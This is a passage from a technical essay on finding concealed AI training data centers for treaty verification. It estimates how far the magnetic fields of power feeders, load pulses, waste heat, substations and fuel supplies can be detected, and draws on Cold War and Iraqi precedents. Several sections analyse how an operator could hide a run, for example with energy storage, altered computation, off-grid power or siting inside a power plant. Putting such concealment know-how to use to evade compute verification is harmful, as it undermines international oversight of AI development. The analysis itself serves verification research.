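But the swing also travels along the lines that deliver the site's power. If the whole 7 MW swing passes through that overhead line at 132 kV, the line's sidebands are 3% of its main current. At 1 kilometer, the balanced currents produce sidebands of 34 pT and the net current produces up to 107 pT, as much as the feeder might produce at 100 meters. Sidebands therefore show that something on this part of the grid pulses like a training run. To learn whether the nearest cable serves that load, the searcher has to measure at several points and see where the sidebands get stronger.

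*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* points out that when a run spans several sites, their loads all follow the same cycle, even if the sites connect to different substations. An inspector could therefore record a declared data center's load and look for the same irregular rhythm in the magnetic field of a feeder whose load is unknown. A match would be weak evidence if both sites share power lines, because the declared site's load swings may have reached the feeder through them. It would be much stronger evidence if the sites were on separate grids.

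Data centers can produce sidebands without training anything. Cheerla lists currents at 49 and 71 hertz that engineers measured inside a Meta facility in 2017. These frequencies are 11 hertz below and above 60, as the formula predicts for an 11-hertz swing, but they came from power supplies interacting with the building's wiring. Dominion once recorded an oscillation of about 14.7 hertz that lasted two hours, and the owner of a data center traced it to the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies. Such an oscillation would help distinguish a data center from a mine, since mines often lack this equipment, but a searcher couldn't count on one occurring.

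### Batteries, smoothing and mixed work

An operator can remove the pulse with an energy store that supplies power while the chips calculate and recharges while they exchange results. For the 28,000 H100s, power draw swings by 18.7 MW. To flatten this swing, the store supplies 3.7 MW for 0.8 seconds, then recharges at 15 MW for 0.2 seconds. Each cycle moves only about 3 megajoules, less than a kettle uses in half an hour.

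The expense comes instead from factors that Kimpson and colleagues mention: the electronics, which must handle the full swing; the wear from charging and discharging once per cycle (86,400 times a day in this example); and the energy lost each time. The store doesn't slow the training. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, where the pulse remains visible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes analog sensors of this kind for declared data centers, but someone standing above a hidden feeder can't install them.

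Grid companies' own rules may also lead compute sites to smooth their power swings. According to Cheerla, Southern Company limits the swings of a large load to 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 hertz and 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 hertz, measured in steps of 0.1 hertz. If the limit refers to amplitude, a cluster of 100,000 H100s with a 24.9 MW swing would have to smooth its load, but the 50 MW site with a 7 MW swing would not. A rule like this would remove this sign of a compute site from the largest lawful clusters but leave it on many smaller ones.

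An operator without energy storage can try to hide training by changing the computation itself. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of doing this, and only extreme variation in the amount of calculation per cycle hid much from their detection program. The best version hid 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the program still caught 87% of the runs. In a small test on real hardware, the extreme variations required 93 to 267% more computing to train a model equally well, so the operator would need about two to four times as many chips or as much time.

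Mixing training with other work did not hide it in these simulations, even when training made up only a fifth of the load. Raising the chips' power during the exchange did not hide it either. But the simulated meter was on the site's own supply, and its noise was far below the natural fluctuations of the load. At 100 meters, the sensor's noise matters. If training is a fifth of the load, the 38 pT sidebands shrink to about 8 pT, barely more than the 6 pT of noise in each piece of the recording. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* notes that inference can run on smaller groups of synchronized servers, which makes its power swings smaller. A hidden site that only runs inference may never produce a clear pulse.

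### How the load responds to a fault on the grid

Short circuits on power lines make the voltage dip for a fraction of a second over a wide area. A heater then draws less current, but a computer's power supply draws more, because it is designed to keep its power constant. Cheerla describes a data center of about 200 MW whose internal voltage fell by half while its current rose from 1,400 to 2,800 amperes. In another event, the current at two cryptocurrency mines in Texas rose to 150–160% of its previous level. Only a sensor beside the cable could use this difference to tell electronic loads from heaters. Nearby lines can carry thousands of extra amperes during a short circuit, and at 100 meters their fields would hide the feeder's.

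If a voltage dip is deep or long enough, or if several follow each other, many data centers switch to batteries and then to generators. On July 22, 2026, a single fault on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia caused data centers to take about 3,800 MW off the grid. Once their generators have started, data centers typically stay off the grid for at least 20 to 30 minutes, though some sites in other events came back in less than a minute. The feeder's magnetic field would almost vanish during that time, and a sensor 100 meters away could detect the change as easily as it had detected the field.

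A load that drops off the grid after a fault isn't necessarily a data center. Hospitals also have backup generators, and cryptocurrency mines drop off without them. The Texas grid operator has examined 32 events since 2023 in which loads had to ride out a disturbance and at least 100 MW was involved. Twenty-eight involved cryptocurrency mining and none involved a traditional data center. After one fault, one mine recovered in five minutes and another took two hours, so the time a load takes to recover wouldn't show whether it is a data center. A searcher might also have to wait months for a suitable fault.

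### Which signs reach 100 meters

The table gives calculated fields for the 50 MW feeder at 132 kV. Each range runs from the field of the balanced currents alone to the field with a net current of 1%, and assumes no smoothing. The size of the 5 to 30 hertz fluctuations is assumed because published figures are hard to find.

| Sign | Share of the feeder's current | Field at 100 m | Sensor position |
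|---|---|---|---|
| Steady load over weeks | 100% | 0.54–4.4 nT | 100 m, if other lines are far away |
| Load lost after a fault | Up to 100% | 0.54–4.4 nT | 100 m |
| Pulse of about 1 Hz | 7% per sideband | 38–310 pT | 100 m, on the ground |
| Fifth harmonic | 2% | 11 pT (balanced) | Beside the cable, or in very remote places |
| Fluctuations of 5–30 Hz | 0.5% per sideband (assumed) | 3–22 pT | Beside the cable for the weaker values |
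| Current rise during a voltage dip | 50–100% extra for a fraction of a second | Hidden by fault currents in other lines | Beside the cable |

Finer detail requires measuring even closer to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment that used a current probe around a chip's supply cables, measuring at up to 10 megahertz, to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy. Power supplies filter out most of this detail before it reaches the feeder, and at 10 megahertz the skin depth in average ground is only 1.6 meters.

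If the feeder is twisted, the sensor could detect these signs only in the magnetic field of the net current, which may not follow every change in the load.

### Monitoring a research reactor from outside

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has long tested whether a plant's activity can be read from its stray fields. *Multi-Informatics for Nuclear Operations Scenarios* describes the laboratory's MINOS program, which combines many kinds of data to work out what a nuclear site is doing. Much of the work concerns the High Flux Isotope Reactor, an 85 MW research reactor. The reactor produces heat rather than electricity and releases it through a cooling tower with electric fans. A data center of similar size has to remove a similar amount of heat, so the cooling equipment is the most relevant part of the comparison.

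*Classification of Nuclear Reactor Operations Using Spatial Importance and Multisensor Networks* (Tibbetts, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) used twelve small boxes around a nuclear reactor, each with a magnetometer and sensors for vibration, pressure, temperature and light. The boxes recorded for about 40 weeks, covering about six cycles of reactor operation. Using data from all twelve, a neural network was 81.1% accurate at judging whether the reactor was on or off. A simpler statistical model was 58.3% accurate, only slightly better than the roughly 55% from always answering "off". Leaving out unhelpful sensors raised accuracy to 88.4% for the neural network and 83.9% for the simpler model. The most useful boxes were near the cooling tower.

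A follow-up study, *Application of Machine Learning for Classification of Nuclear Reactor Operational Status* (2023), used only the magnetometer beside the cooling fans. It split the readings into one-minute recordings and analyzed the frequencies in each. Two programs trained on three operating cycles classified the reactor as on or off during a fourth, with balanced accuracies of 93.3% and 95.7%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the "on" and "off" periods. The errors were scattered in time, so a majority vote over an hour should be more accurate than a single minute's result.

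The magnetometer took only 16 readings a second, too few to follow a 60 hertz field directly. Unless the instrument averages it out, a 60 hertz field appears in the data as a false signal at 4 hertz. The programs may have used this false signal or slower changes in the fans' current, but in either case a cheap instrument was enough at this distance.

This test used the sensor next to the fans, so it did not measure how far the magnetic signal reached. The same paper cites work that detected low-frequency sound from the fans, at 21.4 hertz, about 900 meters from the tower.

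Other teams used different signals. Sandia's *Assessing Electromagnetic Emanations from HFIR's Secondary Coolant System* reports that one of four antennas near the cooling equipment responded to the fans' motion over a broad range of frequencies. Tibbetts and colleagues list earlier trials, including one that used vibration and sound to distinguish "off" from "full power" with 98% accuracy, but whose accuracy was as low as 66% for some levels in between. Another trial combined infrared, electromagnetic and sound measurements to estimate the reactor's power with a typical error of 3.47%. Weather complicates these measurements because fans work harder on a hot day at the same reactor power. The Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation R&D asked researchers to correct for this effect.

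The trials are encouraging for monitoring a known site, but less so for identifying an unknown one. The programs learned from the operators' record of when the reactor was on and off. Investigators would have no such record for a hidden data center, and a program trained at one site may fail at another. The researchers also faced a simpler question, because they already knew that the fans served a reactor.

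### False alarms

Even a good test for training would flag many loads that aren't training sites if an inspector used it widely. Kimpson and colleagues set a 1% false-alarm rate for a five-minute recording, so one recording on each of 1,000 feeders would produce about ten false alarms. Their day-long test has a target rate of 0.1%, which would reduce the number to about one. If only one of the 1,000 feeders served a hidden training site, an alarm from the day-long test would still be false roughly half the time.

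The real odds could be worse, because Kimpson and colleagues set these rates using simulated data centers running inference, and a steel mill or a compressor station may trigger the program far more often. Some lawful computing does too, because servers that process long prompts or evaluate a model on large batches of questions can settle into a cycle like that of training.

Power controllers on the chips can also cause an oscillation. Kimpson and colleagues measured one between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz on a single NVIDIA A100. Dominion's 0.40 hertz falls in this range, but thousands of independent controllers would not stay synchronized, so their combined signal should be weak compared with that of a large training run.

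An inspector could reduce false alarms by recording each known factory and mine in advance and listing its usual frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues suggest such a list for each monitored facility, but they note that an operator who learns what is on it can adjust the training run to match one of the listed frequencies.

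## The power feed compared with a site's other signs

Every test in the last section needs a sensor close to the right cable, usually within 100 meters, so an inspector first has to know which cable to test. A hidden site also has waste heat, a substation, excavated rock and a paper trail. Some of these may lead an inspector to the site long before a magnetometer could.

Searchers still have good reason to start with the feeder. It has to carry current for as long as the chips run, and rock doesn't block its magnetic field the way it blocks a camera's view. The feeder also extends for kilometers beyond the cavern. If a sensor could detect both the feeder and the equipment in the cavern from 100 meters to the side, a searcher could pick up a 10-kilometer feeder anywhere in a strip of 2 square kilometers, but the cavern only within a circle of about 0.03 square kilometers.

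The feeder's main advantage over the site's other signs is its length. Its current flows constantly while the chips run, but so does the site's heat, because nearly all the power that enters has to leave as heat. The feeder's magnetic field passes through rock but weakens with distance. At 100 meters, the field of a 50 MW feeder is no stronger than that of many street cables, and a twisted, well-balanced cable produces almost no field beyond a few meters.

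Getting a sensor close enough is also hard. A helicopter covering 100 square kilometers an hour, the rate worked out earlier, would need 10,000 flying hours to survey a country of a million square kilometers (about the size of Egypt), and twice that to catch feeders running in every direction. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state can refuse to let aircraft fly over it, and that states are the most likely operators of large hidden sites.

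Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. One set of commercial images covering the same country would cost at least $15 million. Images with 10-meter resolution are free.

### Traces of the power supply before it is switched on

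A feeder produces no magnetic field until it carries current, and by then the builder has finished most of the work. The power supply leaves other traces earlier.

The earliest signs of a site are in planning and purchase records. A 50 MW load needs a new high-voltage connection, so the utility has to plan it and someone has to order transformers, switchgear and cable. Suppliers' records are useful because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes, data centers contain many specialized components besides the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes monitoring purchases of the equipment for building and running data centers. An order for a transformer is weak evidence by itself, since every town's substation needs one, but it is stronger evidence if the buyer has no known use for it.

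At sea, laying the cable may be the best clue, because few ships can do it, whereas on land any contractor with an excavator can dig a cable trench. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* cites an estimate of about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay heavy power cables. These ships belong to a small number of known companies and carry transponders.

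Digging is another sign. A 10-kilometer trench with a working strip 10 meters wide disturbs 10 hectares of ground, which can stay visible from above until the vegetation grows back. The cavern produces much more spoil. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 2,000 square meters of floor space, so a 50 MW site would need roughly 10,000 square meters. Halls of that area and 10 meters high displace 100,000 cubic meters of rock, which swells by about half when it breaks up. The trench would produce perhaps 1,000 truckloads and the cavern around 10,000, an amount that a working mine moves routinely.

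Satellite images can show a data center's construction early, but an analyst could easily miss it. In the imagery study by the Federation of American Scientists, two fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024 at the site of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, five months before its builder, Khazna, announced the project. But the Federation examined these images already knowing the location, and nothing in them indicated a data center rather than a warehouse. The study concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction at known sites than for finding unknown ones.

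#### Substations seen from above

A typical American substation is an open gray lot with steel frames, transformers and busbars. An analyst can recognize one in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters and can roughly estimate the load from its size.

The study's example is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. In July 2024, the local utility marked two substations on a satellite image, an existing one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. Later images show a third substation about as large as the planned one, which suggests another 150 MW. The utility's May 2025 statement supports this estimate, as it expected to deliver an additional 150 MW that autumn, for a total of 300 MW. Epoch AI's method of counting cooling equipment gave a much wider range for the same site, about 200 to 500 MW. However, the substation estimate worked only because the utility had published the capacity of a similar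 substation next door.

In hot, dry countries, substations often stand inside buildings, where images don't show them. The cable from a substation to the data halls may also run underground, and the substation may serve a neighboring site as well. An image of a hidden site might therefore show a large substation with no obvious customer. A magnetometer could then help trace the cables that leave it.

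#### Electricity records

Once the site is running, the utility's records are the most direct evidence of its load. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) distinguish passive monitoring, which uses grid data obtained through espionage, from active monitoring, which uses devices that measure the grid. They suggest estimating a site's computing from its energy use, but warn that such coarse figures may reveal only large violations.

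Their precedent is the work of economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported growth. National totals like these would not expose a 50 MW site, because it uses about 0.44 terawatt-hours a year, while a country that generates 100 terawatt-hours typically loses 5 to 10 in its wires. The meter on the right substation would show the load at once, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that reading it requires the utility's cooperation, and a government hiding the site probably controls the utility.

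### Waste heat and the cavern

The rock around a cavern can't absorb 50 MW for long. In one year, that much heat would warm a cube of granite 330 meters on each side by 20°C. It would also take centuries to reach the surface from a depth of 300 meters, so a thermal camera would see nothing directly above the halls. The operator has to carry the heat out through openings, and the amounts of air or water are large:

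- Air that leaves 10°C warmer than it entered must flow at about 4,000 cubic meters a second. At 10 meters a second, this takes an opening of 20 by 20 meters.
- Evaporation uses about 20 liters of water a second, or 1,800 cubic meters a day.
- A river that takes up all the heat warms by 1°C if it carries 12 cubic meters a second.

Whether a satellite can detect warm exhaust air depends on its resolution. An opening of 20 by 20 meters fills 4% of a 100-meter pixel in Landsat's thermal images, so a difference of 10°C would appear as 0.4°C. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve 3.5 meters, so the same opening would cover about 30 of its pixels. Scher and Thiergart add that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. An outlet equally warm at noon and midnight would stand out from sunlit rock. Deep mines also blow out warm air, but seldom thousands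 of cubic meters a second.

Heat in water is harder to detect. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* calculates the warming from the heat released, the speed of the current, and the width and depth of the water that mixes. With its assumptions scaled down to 50 MW, a current of 4 centimeters a second keeps the warming below 0.3°C, within the natural variation of the sea surface. In nearly still water whose top 10 meters don't mix with the rest, the surface would warm by about 0.8°C. The paper contrasts such cases with a Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 MW, where satellites tracked the warm plume for up to 100 kilometers.

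Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising for detecting concealed data centers because heat is difficult to mask. They also list building underground and releasing heat into a large body of water among the ways to defeat it. An inspector therefore has good reason to examine a warm outlet that appears in a thermal image, but an image that shows no unusual heat doesn't rule out a data center in the area.

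Sound has much the same problem as the magnetic field. A microphone or hydrophone could pick up the transformers' hum at 100 or 120 hertz. The underwater study estimates that a floating listening device could detect a 150–200 MW cluster on the seabed from about 5 to 20 kilometers away. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same tone, so a single sensor could not distinguish them from a data center.

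The cavern itself differs from its surroundings because it contains air instead of rock. Induction mapping could find a hall 10 meters across only down to about 30 meters. Gravity measurements work at greater depths. Removing 100,000 cubic meters of granite would lower gravity at the surface by about 180 parts per billion if the cavern were 100 meters down, and by 20 parts per billion if it were 300 meters down. A good portable gravimeter can resolve 5 to 10 parts per billion, but raising it by 6 centimeters changes the reading as much as a cavern at 300 meters does. Hills, natural caves and ordinary changes in rock density have larger effects. A crew would also have to carry the instrument back and forth over the suspected site.

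The table compares the signs of a grid-connected 50 MW site. The distance for the magnetic field assumes there are other power lines in the area.

| Sign | Distance | Access needed | Easily confused with | First appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder's magnetic field | About 100 m; a few meters if twisted and balanced | On foot or in low flight over the cable | Any other power cable | When current flows |
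| Pylons and substations | Orbit | None | Supplies for towns and factories | During construction |
| Trenches and spoil | Orbit | None | Pipelines, mines, road tunnels | During construction |
| Equipment orders | Any | Suppliers' or customs records | Ordinary grid projects | Before construction |
| Utility records | Any | The utility's help, or espionage | Factories, cryptocurrency mines | Before construction |
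| Heat released into air | Orbit | None | Mine ventilation, factories | When the chips run |
| Heat released into water | Orbit if the water is calm; otherwise near the outlet | None, or access by boat | Other outfalls, natural variation | When the chips run |
| The cavern | About 30 m by induction; 100–300 m by gravity | On foot above the cavern | Mines, caves, changes in rock | After excavation |

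The feeder's magnetic field is therefore a poor starting point for searching a whole country. Searchers must get closer to detect it than to detect any other sign except the cavern, it appears late, and thousands of other cables produce the same field. It becomes useful once another sign, such as a substation with no obvious customer, has narrowed the search to a few tens of square kilometers.

### What the proposals for AI agreements say about power

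Scher and Thiergart list power grid analysis as a verification method and suggest watching both existing grids and off-grid generation for the demand of a large AI data center. But they mainly recommend tracking advanced AI chips, which fewer than 20 factories make. By contrast, hundreds of data centers exceed 10 MW, and over 80% of the electricity that data centers use goes to non-AI work, so a search by power would mostly find lawful sites.

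Another proposal is power accounting at declared data centers, which compares the measured load with what the declared chips should draw. An excess would suggest undeclared chips. At a 50 MW site, an extra thousand H100s and their cooling would add about 1.8 MW, or 3.6%. To detect this from outside, an inspector would have to infer the current from the magnetic field to within a few percent, which requires precise knowledge of the cable's depth and layout. Current sensors clamped around each conductor would measure the current much more accurately, and the inspector could ask for them at a declared site.

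#### Satellites above 10 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW if nobody tries to hide them, because, they say, cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 10 MW AI data center fits into 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small is unusual. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or a supermarket.

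The empirical support comes from one open-source project, Joshua Clymer's program for classifying satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. The result also covers only the share of data centers that the program recognized, and not how many other buildings it flagged by mistake, which would matter just as much in a search of a whole country.

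Public data suggests that finding an AI data center is harder than recognizing one. Epoch AI lists 96 AI data centers with 15.1 GW of computing power, the largest of them 1,037 MW. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the group combines satellite images with building permits and other local documents, and its list covered about 15% of the world's AI computing in November 2025. Epoch AI expected to miss many sites below 100 MW because no news story or database mentions them. A 50 MW data center can therefore stay off the list even if nobody tries to hide it.

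Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Chip records set a looser limit. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is more than enough for a 50 MW site, so the physical search is still necessary.

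#### Geophysical sensing

Koopmanschap and Barten include vibrations from compressors and fans, noise, and electromagnetic emissions from the computing equipment in geophysical sensing. Citing American intelligence guidance, they call it "a confirmation tool, not a search tool", because the sensors have to be near the suspected site. They do not estimate how small a site it could detect. Scher and Thiergart also mention geophysical methods, but for detecting underground construction, and they caution that these may not distinguish a data center from any other tunnel.

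Neither paper seems to consider the feeder's magnetic field separately. Most of the earlier calculations fit the description of magnetic sensing as a confirmation tool, but because a feeder is so long, sensors could also search for it along a boundary. If an inspector knew that a hidden site lay in a mountain valley with no other power lines, a single flight across the valley's entrance could show whether a loaded feeder went in. In a valley with villages, the same flight would also detect the villages' cables.

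### Sites that generate their own power

This method assumes that the power comes from the grid. A site with its own power plant may have no feeder, which limits the method more than sensor capability does. Koopmanschap and Barten describe off-grid generation as a relatively straightforward way to avoid power monitoring at any scale.

Several of the largest AI data centers already use their own gas turbines. Images from September 2025 show turbines on the site of Stargate in Abilene, which has 824 MW for computing. xAI installed turbines across the state border in Mississippi for Colossus 2, its 946 MW successor to the first Memphis site. Epoch AI used turbine permits to estimate the capacity of Meta's Prometheus in Ohio. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power may make this normal. A private power plant would then no longer be suspicious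 in itself.

Gas turbines, however, are easier to see than cables. They stand in rows, and their tall exhaust stacks, large air filters and pipework are recognizable from above. At Colossus, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but an aircraft chartered to inspect the site photographed 35 in the spring of 2025. The company began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints, and satellite images from that October show 12. This case shows that inspectors can use images to check a declared power plant, but it does not show that they could find a hidden one, because the turbines stood in the open and the public knew where to look.

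Burning fuel on site also increases the heat. A gas turbine that turns 38% of its fuel energy into electricity needs about 130 MW of gas to produce 50 MW. All 130 MW eventually leaves as heat, more than two and a half times the heat from a site that draws 50 MW from the grid. Most of the added heat is in exhaust gas at several hundred degrees, which contrasts far more strongly with its surroundings than the warm air from chips. HotSat-2 works at infrared wavelengths that suit hot objects like exhaust stacks but are less suitable for measuring sea temperature, according to the underwater study.

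The site also needs a fuel supply. The 130 MW corresponds to roughly 13,000 cubic meters of natural gas an hour, which in practice requires a pipeline. Diesel generators would burn about 300,000 liters a day, or ten large tanker trucks. A pipeline replaces the feeder as the long object that leads to the site, and it needs its own trench. It is not meant to carry grid current, but many operators protect steel pipes from corrosion with a small rectified current that ripples at 100 or 120 hertz, and some cable locators can detect this ripple.

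A nuclear reactor needs no pipeline or tanker trucks, but it does need more cooling. If the reactor converts a third of its heat into electricity, a 50 MW site releases about 150 MW of heat, including the heat from the chips. Warm water would then be a better sign of the site than anything electrical.

A site needs no feeder only if its generator stands right beside the chips. At Colossus 2, for example, the power has to cross a state border. A cable from a distant plant to a cavern produces the same kind of magnetic field as a feeder from the grid, and that field may be easier to distinguish if the plant is off-grid, because its frequency differs slightly from the grid's.

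The opposite arrangement, which Wasil and colleagues name as a way to evade energy monitoring, puts the data center inside an ordinary power plant. Its cables would lie among others that carry many times as much current. An inspector could compare the fuel the plant burns with the electricity it sends out, but a 50 MW data center would use only 5% of a 1,000 MW plant's output. Pumps, fans and other equipment in a coal-fired plant can use that much.

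### Secret plants and their power supplies

Intelligence agencies faced a similar problem with secret nuclear plants, because enriching uranium by the older methods takes a lot of electricity. During the Cold War, American analysts used the power supply to learn about Soviet atomic sites. In Iraq, a buried feeder helped a large enrichment plant escape notice.

#### The Urals

The Soviet Union built ten closed nuclear cities, most in the Urals and western Siberia. According to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, they stood in dense forest, partly to hide them from spies, and did not appear on maps. Their plants still needed power from the regional grid.

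In *The Decryption of a Picture*, an article in the CIA's journal, Henry Lowenhaupt describes how a colleague showed him a photograph, from the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*, of the control room of the Urals grid in Sverdlovsk. The board on the wall looked like a diagram of the main power plants, the transmission lines and the customers' substations. The colleague teased him that it might show the power feeds to the atomic sites, which they were looking for, and Lowenhaupt took up the challenge. Other information about the grid was scarce, because Soviet censors checked every published article, foreigners could hardly travel in the area, and the only serious accounts of the whole network were two German intelligence reports from 1944.

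American analysts also had aerial and satellite photographs. *Mission to Birch Woods* describes the hope that photographs from the U-2 spy plane would show how much electricity and cooling water the sites used, and so improve estimates of how much bomb material they made. Interpreting the photographs took months because the Soviet plants looked nothing like American ones. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* used early satellite photographs to map power plants, lines and substations, and estimated the region's available capacity at about 6,500 MW.

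In both the magazine photograph and the U-2 missions, the analysts already knew or strongly suspected that the sites existed. They wanted to learn how much the sites produced, and the power supply was a good measure of that. The sites' loads were also large. A 50 MW data center would have used less than 1% of the Urals capacity, too little to notice in an estimate of the regional total.

#### Tarmiya

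Iraq built its plant at Tarmiya to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, a method from the Second World War that needs powerful magnets. A map in Physics Today (1992) shows the plant and a duplicate at Ash Sharqat, both meant for industrial-scale production. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* says that intelligence agencies had always assumed they would detect such a large, energy-intensive program early. They also did not expect anyone to use such an outdated method, which probably made them less likely to look for it.

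Iraq's Tarmiya plant had no security fence and no visible electrical capacity, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors only later discovered that a 30 kV underground cable supplied it from a 150 MW substation several kilometers away. The plant had room for 90 separators, and eight were running in September 1990. Its purchases did not expose it in time either. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* explains that Iraq bought parts abroad without telling suppliers what they were for, and that the program came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War, when United Nations inspectors arrived.

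Magnetometers sensitive enough to measure the power feed's estimated magnetic field had existed since the 1970s. At 30 kV, the full 150 MW would require about 2,900 amperes per phase. If the load was proportional to the number of separators, eight of them drew around 13 MW, or 260 amperes per phase, slightly more current than the 50 MW feeder carried in the earlier examples. With the same cable spacing and a net current of 1%, the field at 100 meters would have been about 0.6 to 5 nT.

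But Tarmiya lay inside a large military security zone, so before the war nobody could have walked the cable's route or flown low over it without Iraq's consent. After the war, inspectors could enter the plant. A magnetic survey would have been most useful to an inspector who had access to the area around the substation but no reason yet to visit Tarmiya, because the buried cable ran from the substation to the plant.
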